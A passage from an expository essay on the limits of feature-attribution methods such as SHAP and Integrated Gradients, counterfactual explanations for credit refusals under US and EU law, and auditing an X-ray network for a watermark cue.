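| x/2 up to x = 2, then 2x − 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 | +2 |
| 5 − x/2 up to x = 2, then x(4 − x) | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

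The models in the top two rows have the same attribution, but one improves when x falls and the other when x rises. The model in the bottom row behaves exactly like the medicine model for every x above 2, yet its attribution has the opposite sign because the two models differ far away, at the baseline.

The central theorem generalises this table. Pick any behaviour of the score near the present input, and pick any number. Some model has that behaviour and also gives the feature that number as its attribution. Two assumptions are necessary:

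- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black image usually satisfies this, and so does a single training example.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models do not.

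The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. When a model uses just one feature, these two properties require that feature's attribution to equal the model's score at the input minus its score at the baseline. Changing the model's score at the baseline therefore changes the attribution, even if the model stays the same near the input.

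When an attribution method is complete and linear, a user who sees only the attribution can't beat random guessing, in the worst case, at deciding whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. The user's accuracy is measured on the least favourable model whose score rises and on the least favourable model whose score falls. Tossing a coin gets 50% on each, and always answering "rises" gets 100% and 0%. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can make the two rates add up to more than 100%.

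The theorem is about worst cases, and it limits what users can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It doesn't mean that SHAP points the wrong way half the time on networks that people actually train. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands, but both methods satisfy completeness and linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they claim that the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25 to 50% of cases. Take n = 2 and baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 2.5, so the signs differ about 30% of the time. (The conditions in the paper's main text are too loose for the claim.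 A single baseline of 0.8 meets them, and with n = 2 the signs then differ only about 2% of the time. The claim does hold for baselines that average zero.)

Experiments on real data used ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections, with 20 test examples from each. For each example, the experiments moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, to see whether higher values raised the score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

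The experiment is less damning than the theorem because it tests only one way of reading an attribution, in which a large value means "raise this feature", while the theorem covers every possible reading. The experiment's reading would fail about half the time even in a linear model with the average as its baseline, because a feature with a positive weight gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. That may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value can lie below its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the reading by citing published work that uses attributions this way. The defence is fair, but it means the experiment is partly a test of a poor way of using attributions.

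Several methods still work despite the theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that slopes reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change affects the score. Someone who knows that a model is nearly linear can recover the direction of the effect from an attribution. Anyone who can run the model can also try the change. If the score can't change faster than the feature does, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% effect from a 5% change in one feature after five runs at random values. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels.

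*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that the game whose solution is the Shapley value doesn't match the uses people propose for it, and advises against using these values outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. They are a poor match for giving advice partly because a Shapley value averages the effects of moves from the baseline to a person's actual data, while the person starts from the actual data and wants to move somewhere else.

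### Reasons for a refusal and ways to reverse it

The bank in the earlier example scores applicants as 1 + 3 · income − 4 · debt, with income and debt in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $20,000 scores 8. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 10. Applicants who only just pass have an average income of $60,000 and an average debt of $22,500, while the averages for all applicants are $40,000 and $15,000.

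| | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution compared with those who just passed | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Contribution compared with all applicants | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Single change that would lift the score to 10 | $6,700 more | $5,000 less | +2 |

When a refused loan applicant is compared with people who were barely approved, her income explains the refusal and her debt counts in her favour. Yet she would get the loan if she paid off $5,000 of that debt. An explanation that listed only her income would be true, but she might spend a year looking for a better job when she could have used her savings to pay down the debt.

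She may want the reasons anyway, because reasons help people contest a decision. If the bank has confused her with someone who earns less, the −3 for income can prompt her to check the income figure it used. A list of useful changes won't reveal that error, though it helps people who want a different decision next time.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who were at or slightly above the passing score, or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants.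 Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

These two baselines correspond to the top two rows of the table. The first gives "income" as the reason for the refusal and the second gives "debt", so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons. The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a system that adds up points. A neural network has no such scores, so a lender using one would need an attribution method to create them, and would have to choose a baseline and a way to divide the difference from it among the factors. Shapley values with the same comparison group are a natural extension, since they agree with the commentary's methods whenever the score is a plain sum.

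The commentary doesn't require a lender to give advice. A notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so it need not show whether a longer or shorter residence would help. The notice must accurately state the factors the lender scored, even when the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be useful.

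This part of the commentary still appears to stand, although the CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. The core changes concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The amended rule took effect on July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's website kept the comment on selecting reasons after that date. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes an October 29 lawsuit that challenges the elimination or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B.

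European law comes closer to the bottom row of the table. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator because of an automated credit score. The company that produced the score told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

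The Court held that EU data protection law gives her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that, for a score like hers, the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it showed her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

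By using the word "could", the Court permits an explanation by variation but doesn't require one. A slope wouldn't meet the Court's description in most cases, because a tiny change in the data rarely turns a refusal into an approval. The applicant would need a change large enough to alter the result, such as $5,000 less debt. The Court also states that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that the explanation must make clear which of their data the company used. If the bank told an applicant only that $5,000 less debt would have been enough, she wouldn't know whether it had also considered her address.

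The Court also said that if the company had calculated one result for the operator and reported another to the woman, it would have to explain why the two differed.

### Finding a change that works

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. The usual version looks for the altered input x* that reverses the decision with the smallest change:

minimise the distance between x and x*, subject to f(x*) ≥ the passing score

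For a linear score and ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual lies along the gradient. The applicant would need $2,400 more income and $3,200 less debt, which adds 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 points. The gradient gives a good counterfactual here only because the score has the same slopes everywhere.

Suppose the bank also gives 2 points to anyone with at least $10,000 in savings. For an applicant with $4,000, the slope for savings is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that saving would help, even though another $6,000 would get her the loan. The gradient of the final decision is even less useful, because the decision stays at "refused" until the score reaches 10 and then jumps. A gradient can also be largest for something the applicant can't change, such as her age. Holding such features fixed in the search is easy, but the bank has to know which they are.

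Even a change calculated to be large enough may fail in practice if it brings other changes with it, as with the customers whose higher incomes came with bigger mortgages. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes how later research moved from the nearest counterfactual to "minimal interventions", the actions that achieve the result with the least effort once their consequences are included. Attributions don't include such consequences either. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal claims about the world only with further assumptions about how the data arose.

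**Several reasons at once.** A correct reason for a refusal can be no help to an applicant when a second reason would be enough by itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing rules. A family has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home. In the same way, removing either wheel doesn't change the bicycle score that needs only one.

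Arunkumar V applies a known result from logic. Changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse a refusal only if those facts include at least one from every reason sufficient for the refusal. In six of the paper's seven rule systems, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that met this condition. The paper counts every possible combination of facts equally, so these percentages are not estimates for real applicants.

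Twenty language models then wrote explanations for refusals in these systems. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the cited reasons were true did not help identify the explanations that would work (it scored 0.49, where chance is 0.5). Of the explanations that covered one true reason in full, 37% left the applicant with another refusal. The most capable models cited enough facts in 92 to 99% of the refusals with several reasons, though most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80% when there were four or more. These figures are somewhat generous, because an explanation counted as working if any change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision, even if it didn't mention that change.

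The study concerns fixed rules, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with learned scores. But the cause is the structure of the decision, and a network can easily learn that structure. A bank can check for it by making the proposed change to the applicant's data and running the model again.

One can also combine the two kinds of explanation. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes a person's data and a counterfactual that reverses the decision, and divides the change in the score among the features. The applicant would learn how much each part of the plan contributes. She would still have to carry out the whole plan, because completing one part alone would not necessarily raise her score by that part's share.

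### What people prefer and what they understand

User studies give some support to explaining a refusal by describing what would change it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* cites studies in which people generally found these counterfactuals more useful for deciding what to do than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable outcome. It also cites evidence that counterfactuals ignoring a person's needs can be worse than such lists.

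People do not always prefer the counterfactual that requires the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 20 online workers to choose among counterfactuals, and they chose the nearest one in only about 64% of cases. In a follow-up, 41 people dealt with realistic credit applications over two days, and a model of their personal preferences predicted their choices 84% of the time. Both samples are small, but the result is hardly surprising, since a distance metric can treat $5,000 of debt and $5,000 of income as equal even when they matter differently to the applicant.

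These studies measure what people like, not whether they mistake a contribution for advice. Direct tests of that confusion are hard to find, although one would be simple to run. Researchers could show people the +3 for the dose of medicine and ask what would happen if the dose went up. For now, the evidence comes mainly from published applications like the cancer study, which specialists wrote.

### Auditing a model for an irrelevant cue

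An auditor's problem differs from an applicant's. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a network that may be using a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Let w be 1 if the X-ray has the mark and d be 1 if it shows signs of disease, and suppose the network computes min(1, w + d). The auditor takes four X-rays, removes the mark from those that have it, and adds it to those that don't.

| X-ray | Original score | Score after the edit |
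|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with the mark | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, with the mark | 1 | 0 |
| Diseased, without the mark | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, without the mark | 0 | 1 |

An auditor who edited only diseased patients' X-rays would see no change in the output and might clear the network. A diseased patient's X-ray with the mark is like the bicycle with two visible wheels. Both slopes are zero, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the mark 0.5 when they compare the X-ray with a baseline that has neither feature. They therefore reveal the cue even though removing it has no effect in this case. The edited X-rays of healthy patients show why the cue matters, because the mark alone makes the network report a disease that isn't there.

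The attribution's great advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to suspect the mark beforehand, as they would to edit it out. But a blank spot on the heatmap doesn't prove that the network ignored the mark there, because a mark gets no credit if it matches the baseline. This happens when a black mark is compared with a black baseline, or when the baseline image contains the same mark.

Non-zero attributions can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs. In both papers, a relevant feature is one that belongs to some smallest set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction.

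For the diseased patient without the mark, the signs of disease fix the score at 1, so the mark is irrelevant in this sense. If the four kinds of X-ray are equally common, the average score is 0.75, and the Shapley values relative to that average are 0.375 for the disease and −0.125 for the missing mark. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* says such values are incorrect and will mislead decision makers. They would certainly mislead a doctor who wanted to know what determined this patient's diagnosis. But the −0.125 is a useful clue for the auditor, because the mark's Shapley value can be non-zero only if the network responds to the mark in some X-rays.

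To confirm that the network relies on the watermark, the auditor should compare its outputs for each X-ray with and without the mark. Once the auditor knows where the mark is, two runs per X-ray are enough, provided that the edit doesn't leave traces the network also responds to. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate 20,000 runs, but they define reliance on a cue as a response to limited changes in its value, and their estimate allows ten watermark pixels to vary in any combination. The auditor doesn't need to test those combinations, because a watermark is normally either present or absent.

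The auditor may also want to know whether the hospital would be better off with a network that ignores the mark. If the mark usually accompanies the disease there, erasing it could lower the network's accuracy on the hospital's own X-rays, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the mark was harmless or even helpful. A fairer test uses X-rays from another hospital, or a selection in which healthy and diseased patients have the mark equally often.
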